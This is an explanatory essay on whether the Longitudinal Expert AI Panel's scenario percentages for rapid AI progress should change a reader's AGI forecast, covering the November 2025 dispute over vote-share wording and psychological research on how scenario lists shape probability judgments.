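# Should Expert Survey Percentages About AI Scenarios Change Your Own AGI Forecast?

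## The survey figure and the dispute over it

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from people who build or study AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in June 2025 and published the first results that November. On average, the experts gave 23% to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. Many people's own forecasts are far from 23%. Some think such progress before 2031 is almost impossible, while several heads of AI companies expect that much progress or more. The question for all of them is whether the survey gives them a reason to change their forecasts, and by how much.

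A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Their credence before considering a piece of evidence is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior. Someone who thought rapid progress 2% likely, read the LEAP result and then thought it 5% likely had a prior of 2% and a posterior of 5%. Expert opinion is indirect evidence about the future of AI. It is relevant only if the experts have noticed or understood something that the reader has not. A reader who already knew roughly what experts think has that knowledge in their prior and should not count it again.

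Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means, loosely, AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. There is no standard definition. Some survey researchers ask when machines will be able to do every task, others ask about every occupation, and some writers require that the machine also learn as quickly as a person does. Two people can therefore agree about what AI will do by 2032 and still give different probabilities for "AGI by 2032".

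### The panel and its three scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. The same questions go to 60 superforecasters, who are people with a record of highly accurate forecasts. Most of them qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the American public also take part. FRI sends out a new round of questions, or wave, every month and plans to continue through 2028.

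Most LEAP questions concern quantities that people will be able to look up. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American work hours in 2030 and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. No such statistic exists for the first-wave question about general AI progress. Panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, under slow, moderate and rapid progress. They were told to consider what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone has adopted them. A capability counts if some system has it at roughly professional reliability, at a computing cost no higher than a human professional's pay for the same time.

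In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review at the level of a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can produce a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major-label release. Household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than people do and with occasional help. Long novels still need heavy human rewriting, and scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run laboratories.

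In the rapid scenario, AI is far more capable. No freelance software engineer can outperform it, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or less. A single AI agent can write a novel fit for a Pulitzer Prize, turn it into a film and negotiate both contracts. A robot can walk into any home in the world, make the local hot drink, do the washing-up and repair the plumbing, faster and more reliably than most people.

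The moderate scenario lies between these, and panelists differed on how far off it is. One reasoned that if recent trends hold, AI in 2030 will complete software tasks that take people weeks or months, which sounded mostly like the moderate scenario. Another thought companies could already reach it by properly integrating existing products, but had some doubt about the robots.

The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate. Murphy and colleagues report averages for this question, rather than the medians they use for most others, because each person's three figures have to add up to 100%. These percentages are called "scenario weights" here because critics came to doubt that they are probabilities at all. The average member of the public gave the rapid scenario 26%, slightly more than the experts did, although on most LEAP questions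 the public expected less progress. The gap is larger than sampling noise would explain (the 95% confidence intervals are 25.5 to 26.4% for the public and 22.1 to 23.7% for the experts). Those intervals describe uncertainty about the averages, and individual experts differ much more than that. When asked how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

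Murphy and colleagues used the 23% to argue that most of the expert panel rejected optimists' short timelines, such as AI company leaders' forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Within three days of publication, the same figure was being used against a sceptic.

### The exchange of November 2025

The sceptic was Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. On 8 November, two days before FRI released its report, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000 in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, which she later renamed *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league.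 Bouchard estimated that a human professional needs 23 years, using assumptions she deliberately made unfavourable to the human. She argued that more data and computing power cannot close this gap, partly because the data do not exist for most human skills and partly because there is not enough electricity.

Other people's forecasts came up only in passing. Bouchard said that her real best guess might be below 1 in 10,000, and that she was tempted to give a higher number only because she felt an urge to herd toward other people's predictions, which she considered a bad practice. She also said that AI experts and superforecasters put the median year for AGI after 2045, so she looked much less of an outlier among them than on the Forum.

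David Mathers replied to that remark in a comment under the post on the morning of 13 November. He worked at FRI, though not on the design of LEAP, and had answered the survey as a superforecaster. He wrote that her figure was probably out of line with expert opinion as well, citing the 23%, which he called a median, and quoting the rapid scenario. He inferred that people who give that scenario a 23% chance by 2030 are unlikely to put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, though he did not equate the scenario with AGI.

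Bouchard replied within minutes that the chance of the rapid scenario was "much less than a 1 in 10,000" and asked for a link to the survey. She also said, and meant literally, that she would sooner expect to learn that John F. Kennedy was still alive. The panel's figure of 23% is 2,300 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

Mathers objected to how extreme Bouchard's figure was, but he did not want her to adopt the experts' number. He had not adopted it himself. As far as he could remember, he had given the rapid scenario 2 or 3%, about a tenth of the panel's average. When Bouchard answered that she could hardly update on a survey she had not seen, he argued that hearing about it from him was enough. Unless she was very confident that he was lying or mistaken, or that FRI had put together an incompetent panel, he thought she had to accept a decent chance that her estimate was several orders of magnitude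 below the median expert's. If she had already known that, he thought she had probably been wrong to go so low in the first place. He conceded that the epistemology of disagreement is complicated and that it may sometimes be fine to hold out against a consensus.

This argument is better than it may look, because it needs only weak evidence from the survey. A credence of 1 in 10,000 leaves almost no room for the possibility that the experts know something, and even a fairly poor survey could justify giving that possibility a probability above 1 in 10,000. But the argument depends on Mathers having described the survey correctly.

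Bouchard answered that evening that a report of other people's opinions might contain nothing new to her, depending on whom FRI had asked, and that people who keep updating on one another can change their views a lot for no good reason. She would keep an open mind until she had read the report. By the next morning she had found it. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) complained that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI and that panelists had no way to reject all three scenarios. She soon added that FRI had asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote in 2030 and had then reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. In the discussion that followed, she used a 2023 survey of AI researchers to show how much a definition can matter. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance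 of something like AGI was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations".

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI that year, thought that most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025 and that FRI's summary was only slightly inaccurate. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, defended the question as one item in a large portfolio but agreed that the published wording needed correcting. FRI had changed it by 2 December.

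Mathers changed his mind faster, writing on 18 November that Bouchard had moved him "quite a lot". In the comments on *A major flaw*, he explained that he had misread the percentage as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes, when it was a forecast of the share of votes. Since he had made this mistake as one of the forecasters, he took it as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. He "largely, although not entirely" withdrew the claim that she should update on the result. He also became less sure that even well-designed surveys are strong evidence of what experts believe, because answers in an earlier FRI survey about human extinction had varied greatly with the format of the question.

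Mathers still maintained that the survey suggests Bouchard is far from expert opinion. He now called it suggestive evidence where he had earlier thought it very strong. His own guess was that several orders of magnitude separated her from the true median of experts and superforecasters, and he admitted that he could not prove it. His supporting argument used the corrected reading of the question. Someone who expects about a quarter of the panel to vote "rapid" in 2030 presumably expects a world near the top of the moderate scenario, and such a person can hardly think AGI by 2032 a one-in-100,000 event. (Bouchard pointed out that her figure had been 1 in 10,000, and for the rapid scenario, which she considered a much higher bar than AGI.)

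His fallback position is plausible. Expert opinion would match Bouchard's only if the faults in the question had inflated the answer more than two-thousandfold. That would be a remarkable distortion, although the extinction survey had produced an even larger gap between two ways of asking. Bouchard accepted that she was far from the experts more readily than she accepted that this was a reason to move toward them. She wrote that she would worry if no significant share of experts held a view like hers, but that her distance from the median did not worry her. On 28 November she revised her forecast to significantly less than 1 in 5,000 for AGI before the end of 2034, which was a lower probability than her earlier forecast, for a later date.

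FRI has since put the matter to its panel more directly. The wave behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) asked for timelines for AGI and for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, and so supplies material that neither side had in November 2025. Whichever wave a person starts from, the step from a published percentage to a changed credence is really a chain, and it holds only if each of these links does:

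1. The percentage is the experts' probability that the scenario will come about, and not some other quantity such as a forecast of votes.
2. The experts would have given a similar figure if the survey had offered them a different list of scenarios.
3. A probability for the scenario by the end of 2030 implies something about AGI, on the definition and by the date that the person has in mind.
4. The people who answered are a fair sample of experts, and such experts forecast AI well enough for their opinion to carry information.
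5. The person has good reason to let that opinion count against their own reading of the evidence.
6. The evidence is strong enough, given the person's prior and what they already knew of expert opinion, to justify a move of the size proposed.

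## Vote shares reported as probabilities

Taken literally, the 23% is a forecast of a vote share, not anyone's probability of rapid progress. FRI asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" the slow, moderate or rapid scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". In December 2030, it plans to ask the same panel, or a new one with a similar mix of experts, which scenario best matches the progress AI has made, and count the answers. Someone who wrote 23% next to "rapid" was predicting that 23% of respondents would choose it, which is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will say.

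In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues described these answers in several ways. They wrote in the executive summary that respondents had forecast what "the average LEAP panelist" would say in 2030, and in the next lines that the average expert saw "a 23% chance of the world most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. In footnotes they said they had asked for "the probability that LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. The question itself was in an appendix. Bouchard could not convince FRI that this was an error, and handed the argument to titotal, another Forum writer, whose mathematics she thought would be more persuasive. In December 2025 titotal posted an analysis that separates three quantities:

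- the probability that progress will be rapid;
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice;
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid".

FRI asked for the share of panelists who would vote for "rapid". Its footnotes came closest to describing the answers as the chance that "rapid" wins the vote, and its main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

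### How the three numbers come apart

In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she sees a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If it does not happen, she still sees a 20% chance of that result, because she thinks experts are a little too easily impressed. Her probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases in which the panel wrongly chooses "rapid".

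This can happen even with an unbiased panel. If the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer is 28%, still above her 23%. Because she thinks rapid progress is much less likely than not, she should expect more mistaken votes for "rapid" than against it. For someone who thought rapid progress more likely than not, the same errors would lower the answer.

For the vote share, titotal imagined a panel of 57 people. The expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it does not, but she has to give one number. Her probability-weighted average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. Her median outcome is 13 people, or 23%, which matches her credence only by coincidence. (The totals in titotal's post are 20 and 11, a small slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The same beliefs therefore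 justify an answer of 37% or 23%, depending on what FRI rewards.

With squared-error scoring, the penalty is the square of the distance between forecast and result. If she guesses x people, her expected penalty is 0.23(49 − x)² + 0.77(13 − x)², which is smallest at the average, 21.3, even though she is sure the result will be either 13 or 49. A guess of 13 would be exactly right 77% of the time, but the rest of the time it would miss by 36 people, for a penalty of 1,296. Her expected penalty would be 298, against 229 for a guess of 21.3.

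Absolute-error scoring counts how many people her guess is off by. Moving her guess from 13 to 14 has a 23% chance of bringing her one person closer and a 77% chance of taking her one person further away, so she should stay at 13. The same is true whether she thinks rapid progress is 1% or 49% likely, but once her credence passes one half, she should guess 49 people.

Murphy and colleagues score this kind of forecast by squared error, and note in a footnote that a forecaster does best under this rule by reporting her average expectation. They add that large prizes for the top performers can weaken this incentive because they reward more extreme forecasts. But as titotal pointed out, there is no reason to expect people to work any of this out in the middle of a long survey.

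### Volcanoes and elections

Bouchard had reached the same difficulty through an analogy. In *A major flaw* and the comments below it, she imagined asking volcanologists what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. By 2050 everyone will know, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should apparently answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%, so neither answer gives the respondent's probability of an eruption.

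Her reasoning is correct for absolute-error scoring. Under squared error, the best answers are 51% and 49%, because the average of 0 and 100, weighted by the probability of an eruption, equals that probability. So the format can work, but only if the future panel is certain to agree on the right answer and respondents understand that they should report an average even when they expect no outcome close to it.

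Bouchard's other analogy is an election. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote, he could have a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of winning according to that model. Voters will split whatever happens, and the size of the split is separate from anyone's confidence about the winner.

The 2030 panel will probably disagree about which scenario happened. People already disagreed about the state of AI in 2025. Murphy mentioned in the discussion that some thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, and another commenter called this "crazy". The panel may well agree if AI has stagnated completely or unmistakably transformed the world, but anything in between is likely to divide them.

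### Working backwards from 23%

It is possible to ask what a vote share would imply if a panelist did everything right. Let p be her probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that she expects to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that she expects to vote "rapid" if it is not. Her expected vote share is v = pa + (1 − p)b. Solving for p gives

p = (v − b) / (a − b).

The table shows what v = 23% implies under different assumptions about the panel.

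| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share voting "rapid" if it is not (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

If the whole panel always votes correctly, the probability equals the vote share, 23%. If a fifth of the panel would see rapid progress when there was none, those mistaken votes account for most of the 23%, and the probability drops to 4%. If only 60% of the panel would acknowledge rapid progress when it arrived, the probability is 33%. FRI did not ask the experts to estimate either share, so readers cannot tell from the answers which of these assumptions the experts were making.

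The median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%. An expert who answered 10% cannot have expected a fifth of the panel to vote "rapid" in a world without rapid progress, because her forecast would then have been at least 20% even if she thought rapid progress impossible. At least a quarter of the experts answered 10% or less, so the assumption that shrinks 23% to 4% cannot be true of the whole panel, provided that its members answered the question FRI asked. It could still be true of many of those who gave higher figures. The experts may also have had different values of a and b in mind, in which case no single calculation on the average answer will recover the average probability.

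The formula also assumes only two possible futures, a simplification titotal acknowledged. An expert who was sure the future would look like the one in Mathers's fallback argument, near the top of the moderate scenario, could give the rapid scenario almost no chance and still answer 25%, because she expected a quarter of her colleagues to round up to it. A 23% vote share is therefore logically compatible even with a probability as low as Bouchard's. It would be odd if most of the panel were in that position, since they would all have to be nearly certain about AI and expect just the right amount of disagreement among their colleagues.

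How much the ambiguity matters depends on a person's starting forecast. Someone who thinks rapid progress by 2030 is 90% likely is above the panel on every line of the table, but someone at 10% cannot tell whether the panel is above or below them, so they do not know whether the survey would raise or lower their forecast.

### Which question the panelists answered

This arithmetic assumes that the panelists were forecasting votes, and many of them probably were not. The request for a percentage of panelists came at the top of a question that ran to three and a half pages, most of it scenario text, and was not repeated at the end. Partway down, the instructions used the wording "you feel best represents your views" for the scenario to select, which directed panelists to their own views rather than everyone else's. titotal argued that respondents probably mixed up the three quantities, since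 FRI's own staff had done so while writing the report, and Mathers, at least, had mixed them up. Members of the public, who got the same text, are even less likely to have noticed that they were supposed to forecast votes. FRI also had to drop another question from these waves, on the use of AI in American schools, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

The written reasons that Murphy and colleagues quote are about AI, not other panelists. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Another thought that the last three years of progress had been immense and could lead to highly autonomous systems within five more. This is only weak evidence that people gave their own probabilities, since the quotations are a small selection and anyone forecasting the vote would also have to start by thinking about AI. FRI collected reasons for every forecast, so it could get better evidence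 by counting how many mention the panel.

To the extent that panelists ignored the wording and wrote down how likely they thought each scenario was, the original "23% chance" happened to be accurate. If they all did so, the backward calculation is unnecessary. But the published average probably mixes personal probabilities, chances of winning the vote and expected vote shares in unknown proportions, and titotal is right that the result will therefore always need a caveat.

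### FRI's case for asking about votes

FRI asks people to predict a vote, rather than how likely rapid progress is, because it wants to find out over several years which groups forecast AI accurately. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a vote would give FRI an agreed result for scoring forecasts and rewarding accuracy. Murphy acknowledged that some people find predicted votes unintuitive and that others might care less about incentives, but defended the approach because it allows FRI to "incentivize this question".

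Murphy initially also defended the word "probability", as long as the report made clear that it meant the probability of a scenario being the best match. The justification was intersubjective resolution, which means settling a question by people's collective judgment when no outside fact can settle it. Murphy cited Witkowski and colleagues (2017) and Karger and colleagues (2021) for such methods, which rely on the wisdom of crowds. A commenter under titotal's analysis suggested another argument for the format, that researchers often ask about other people's opinions because respondents may be reluctant to reveal their own.

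Using intersubjective resolution to get honest answers does not by itself turn a share of votes into a probability. In the report, Murphy and colleagues describe such methods as rewarding a person according to how her forecasts compare with other participants' forecasts. If both are forecasts of the same event, both are probabilities on the same scale. In the scenario question, however, FRI will compare a forecast with votes cast after the event. The report is also unclear about whether FRI was using these methods. The question text promised an intersubjective metric to keep the voters of 2030 truthful, but a footnote elsewhere states that no question in the first three waves uses intersubjective resolution.

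Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, gave titotal a different argument. Suppose a panelist called Bob will say in 2030 that progress was rapid no matter what has happened. Bob's own verdict is uninformative, but if FRI asks him what the panel will say, he can still make a useful forecast that is separate from his own view, and FRI can reward him if he is right.

It does protect the result from Bob's stubbornness about the verdict. But titotal replied that a single number cannot separate what someone believes about AI from what they believe about the panel. A person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or because they think the panelists are "monkeys who answer randomly". In the second case, a equals b, so the formula's denominator is zero and the answer contains no information about p.

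Karger also objected to the attention the error was getting. He told titotal that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the point about wording was useful but didn't affect them much. This seems right for the report as a whole, and titotal conceded it. For instance, the finding that experts expect less than AI company leaders do also draws on forecasts for white-collar employment and the Millennium Prize Problems. But few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and FRI had cited the scenario question twice in the post announcing the survey. Someone wondering about AGI will turn to that question before the electricity use forecast, as Mathers did.

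FRI changed the wording in three places. According to the corrected sentence, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. This accurately describes FRI's question, but some respondents may have answered a different one.

For future surveys, titotal proposed asking several things separately:

- A. What chance do you give to progress being slow, moderate or rapid?
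- B. What is the chance that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- C. If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will agree with you and choose "rapid"? (And likewise for the other scenarios.)

Question A asks what the expert believes. titotal offered B and C as questions FRI could score, and said FRI could drop one if three were too many. Asking them side by side would also make it obvious that they are different. B is better suited to scoring because the condition in C depends on each respondent's own judgment of whether progress was rapid. FRI would have to settle the dispute it was trying to avoid before it knew whose answers to score. FRI could still ask A, even without a scoreable answer. In the same wave, it asked directly for the probability that AI would reach various levels of impact on society by 2040, told panelists that it would never resolve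 the question because it was inherently subjective, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

### The 2026 study of AI's economic effects

The scenarios soon appeared again in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The researchers asked 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and FRI corrected the LEAP report during that time. Karger and Murphy worked on both the report and the paper.

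In their results section, Karger and colleagues write that participants judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best overall match to AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the introduction, they call the same answers each respondent's "subjective probability that the world will end up in each of these scenarios". The first description sounds more like a probability about the panel's verdict than a share of its votes, so it is closer to titotal's question B. The answers are still metapredictions, but the paper reports them as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The average economist gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, the average superforecaster 12.6% and the average member of the public 18.1%. The incentive argument for metaprediction is also weaker here, since the prizes described in the paper rewarded good explanations, not accuracy.

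They also use these figures as probabilities in their calculations. For example, they checked that each person's overall forecast for the economy was consistent with that person's forecasts under the separate scenarios. They also broke down the variation in the forecasts and concluded that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. This conclusion can hold even if the scenario figures are quite inaccurate. For GDP growth up to 2030, the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two accounts for only about 5% of the variation in expert forecasts. If the probability of rapid progress were 50% and the forecasts within each scenario stayed the same, that share would rise to about 10%.

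Karger and colleagues compare their scenario results with LEAP's. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10% in their study and 20% in LEAP. The medians were 15% and 23% among people from AI companies and policy organisations, 10% and 15% among superforecasters, and 19% and 20% among the public. A change of wording is not the obvious explanation for the gap, because these LEAP answers come from a later wave, in February and early March 2026, in which panelists took an abridged version of the same economic survey. The researchers point to the different samples and dates. Effort may also have contributed, since the full survey took people eight hours on average and the researchers went back to those whose forecasts were inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the economists' median was twice as high in LEAP even though both surveys used the same scenarios, which is a reason not to treat any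 of these medians as precise.

LEAP's median expert gave the rapid scenario 20% in both the first wave and February 2026, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30% both times. Perhaps panelists read any version of the question as a request for their own probabilities, so the wording makes little difference. Or perhaps neither the wording nor their opinions had changed much. To find out, FRI would have to split the panel at random, ask one half how likely rapid progress is and the other half how the panel will vote, and compare the answers.

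## How the list of scenarios shapes the answers

Even if every panelist had ignored the wording about votes and given her own probability for each scenario, FRI would still have chosen how many scenarios to list, how to divide them and what to call them. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that such choices can change the probabilities people report, even when the choices contain no information about the world.

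### The pull toward equal shares

In *Partition priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while the second brings to mind seven, one for each day. Someone who knew nothing about the weather and gave every possibility an equal share would answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second. In four studies, people's answers leaned toward the equal share that the wording suggested. Psychologists use the term "partition dependence" for this tendency of probability judgments to change with how the possibilities are divided up.

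Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) proposed an explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. People start by giving each option on the list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they believe about each one. The same thing happens when a researcher divides a quantity into ranges, so splitting the low end of a scale into more ranges raises the total probability people give to low values. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but Fox and Clemen still found it among leading specialists in decision analysis, a field where eliciting probabilities is routine.

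People tend to give too little probability to possibilities that are missing from a list. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. One group saw the full diagram and gave about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without several of the main causes, to which the first group had given 39%. The second group should therefore have given about 47% to "all other problems", but they gave only 14%.

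A simple model shows how much the pull toward equal shares could matter for LEAP. Let λ (lambda) be the weight that a panelist puts on equal shares, and let "considered" be the probability she would give if the list had no influence on her. With three scenarios,

reported = λ/3 + (1 − λ) × considered,

and so

considered = (reported − λ/3) / (1 − λ).

The table applies this to the average expert's answers.

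| λ | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pull) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 25.7% | 55.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 72.5% | 7.5% |

The 23% for rapid progress corresponds to a considered probability of about 19% at λ = 0.3 and 7.5% at λ = 0.6. The correction is proportionally larger for lower answers. The average economist in the 2026 study of AI's economic effects gave the rapid scenario 14%, which corresponds to less than 6% at λ = 0.3.

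Nobody knows λ for this panel. The experts know a lot about AI, which should make it smaller, but nobody has the kind of experience with AI in 2030 that a weather forecaster has with hot Sundays. In this model, a person's answer can't be lower than λ/3, so each answer sets an upper limit on that person's λ. At least a quarter of the experts gave the rapid scenario 10% or less, so their λ is at most 0.3. Mathers, who remembered answering 2 or 3%, has a λ below 0.1. A λ of 0.6 therefore can't be right for everyone, and the 7.5% figure only illustrates what a strong effect would do. It isn't a serious estimate of the panel's average opinion. The actual λ could also be well below these limits. An expert who answered 10% might have had a λ of 0.3 and thought rapid progress impossible, or a λ of 0 and thought it 10% likely.

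The correction also lowers the slow scenario's probability in the table, because 28% is below a third. All the probability it removes goes to the moderate scenario. The pull toward equal shares would therefore make the experts look less sure of moderate progress than they are. It would not hide a widespread belief that AI is about to stagnate, so if the list did hide such a belief, it did so in some other way.

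FRI would not avoid the problem by asking about the rapid scenario on its own, because a yes-or-no question has two options and pulls answers toward 50%. In the model, the experts who reported 23% would then report 28% if λ is 0.3 and 33% if it is 0.6. Adding a fourth scenario below "slow" would instead lower the 23% to 20.5% or 18% for the same values of λ, although the new option has nothing to do with rapid progress.

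### Detailed descriptions

FRI described each scenario in several paragraphs, and description has an effect of its own. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained it in *Support theory*, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When someone compares hypothesis A with its alternative B, her judged probability of A is

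P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Breaking a scenario into the specific cases it includes, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, brings more evidence to mind, so people usually judge the scenario more likely. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

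LEAP's panelists read long descriptions of household robots, novelists and research laboratories under slow, moderate and rapid progress, but no description of a world in which AI had barely improved since 2025. They could imagine such a world, but according to support theory they would have judged it less likely than if FRI had written it out.

Detail can even make a story seem more likely than one of its own parts. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a 1982 congress (*Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The average answer (geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. An invasion and a break together can't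 be more likely than a break alone, but the invasion supplies a reason for the break and makes it easier to picture.

The rapid scenario combines many claims, but panelists did not have to treat each one as a requirement, because FRI asked which scenario would be the best match. A world with superb AI researchers and poor robot plumbers could still count as rapid. If every claim came true, "rapid" would certainly be the best match, so the chance of the literal scenario is at most the chance that "rapid" is the best match, and usually lower. FRI's first announcement described the result literally, as a 23% chance of a scenario "where AI writes Pulitzer Prize-worthy novels" and independently develops new cures for cancer. When FRI corrected the sentence about votes, it also changed the wording to a scenario "that matches some of these claims".

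### Is "slow" a fair floor?

Bouchard's main complaint was that even the slowest scenario on the list assumed too much progress. In *A major flaw*, she called it "extremely aggressive" and the other two more aggressive still. She would have made the lowest option a world in which AI progress more or less stagnates until 2031, or brings only modest, incremental improvements.

Tereick and Murphy both replied that a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes would still match "slow" best. They are right, so the list does cover every possible future. Bouchard thought the capabilities in the slow scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but under the best-match rule she should still have given "slow" nearly 100%.

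She answered that the rule does not remove what she called an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates stay close to a number or standard they have just seen. Panelists who read that capable household robots are "slow progress" may conclude that people who know the field consider this the low end of normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found something similar in a study of television habits, *Response scales* (1985). They asked some German adults to report their daily viewing on a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Others got a scale whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". In the first group, 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 38% in the second. People apparently inferred from the options how much television is normal.

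If LEAP's panelists did the same, the list could have made all of them more optimistic, which the pull toward equal shares could not have done. The list could also have drawn them to the moderate scenario just because it was in the middle. LEAP's experts gave that scenario 49%. The economists in the 2026 study gave it 47%, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. Both figures may be sincere forecasts, but people who trust the survey designers to put the most likely outcome in the middle would be expected to give similar ones.

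Household robots are Bouchard's best concrete evidence that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. When she checked in December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public site she considers highly optimistic about AI, expected a "reliable and general" household robot in mid-2032, a year and a half after the date in the slow scenario. But the robots in LEAP's slow scenario are neither reliable nor general, so someone could accept the Metaculus date and still think they are likely by 2030. And if the robots came late but the software arrived on time, "slow" could still be the best match.

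Murphy mentioned that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. For them, "slow" was the stagnation option that Bouchard wanted, so it is hard to say that FRI set the floor too high for the panel as a whole. But it also means that two people could expect the same AI in 2030 and choose different scenarios because they disagreed about what the descriptions mean or what AI could already do. One commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately about current capabilities. Murphy said FRI had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey tires people and makes their answers worse in other ways.

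"Slow" is a defensible bottom category if readers take it to mean "slow or less". It poorly describes the least that could happen, but FRI used it that way in its summary, reporting a 28% chance that AI becomes a useful assistant without transforming the world. The 28% combines experts who expected that assistant with any who expected much less. Bouchard had said she would worry only if no significant share of experts agreed with her, and the answers to this question don't show whether a significant share does. Tereick granted that FRI could have added an option for progress that falls behind all three scenarios, which would have taken only one more line.

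### Whether one wording can reveal its own bias

Tereick also offered a reason to think that the list had not distorted the answers much. Panelists gave only 28% to the slow scenario, so most of them apparently did not think it was far too high for a floor. Bouchard replied that nobody can detect a wording effect from the answers to a single wording, and compared the attempt to a drug trial without a control group. If the panel had instead given 95% to slow, 4% to moderate and 1% to rapid, she said, someone could have argued that the panelists had not been swayed by the framing. She argued that if both a high and a low figure for "slow" can be read as proof that the question was harmless, neither figure can prove it.

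In the model above, she is right about LEAP's averages. One reported figure has to determine both λ and the considered probability, and many combinations fit. The 23% is compatible with any λ from 0 to 0.69. But her imaginary result is a bad example, because it really would have been informative. An average of 1% for the rapid scenario is possible only if the panel's average λ is at most 0.03. Answers far from equal shares are evidence against a strong pull toward equal shares, and the actual answers happened to be close enough to a third to leave the matter open. (Neither result could rule out an effect of the labels, which might move answers in any direction.)

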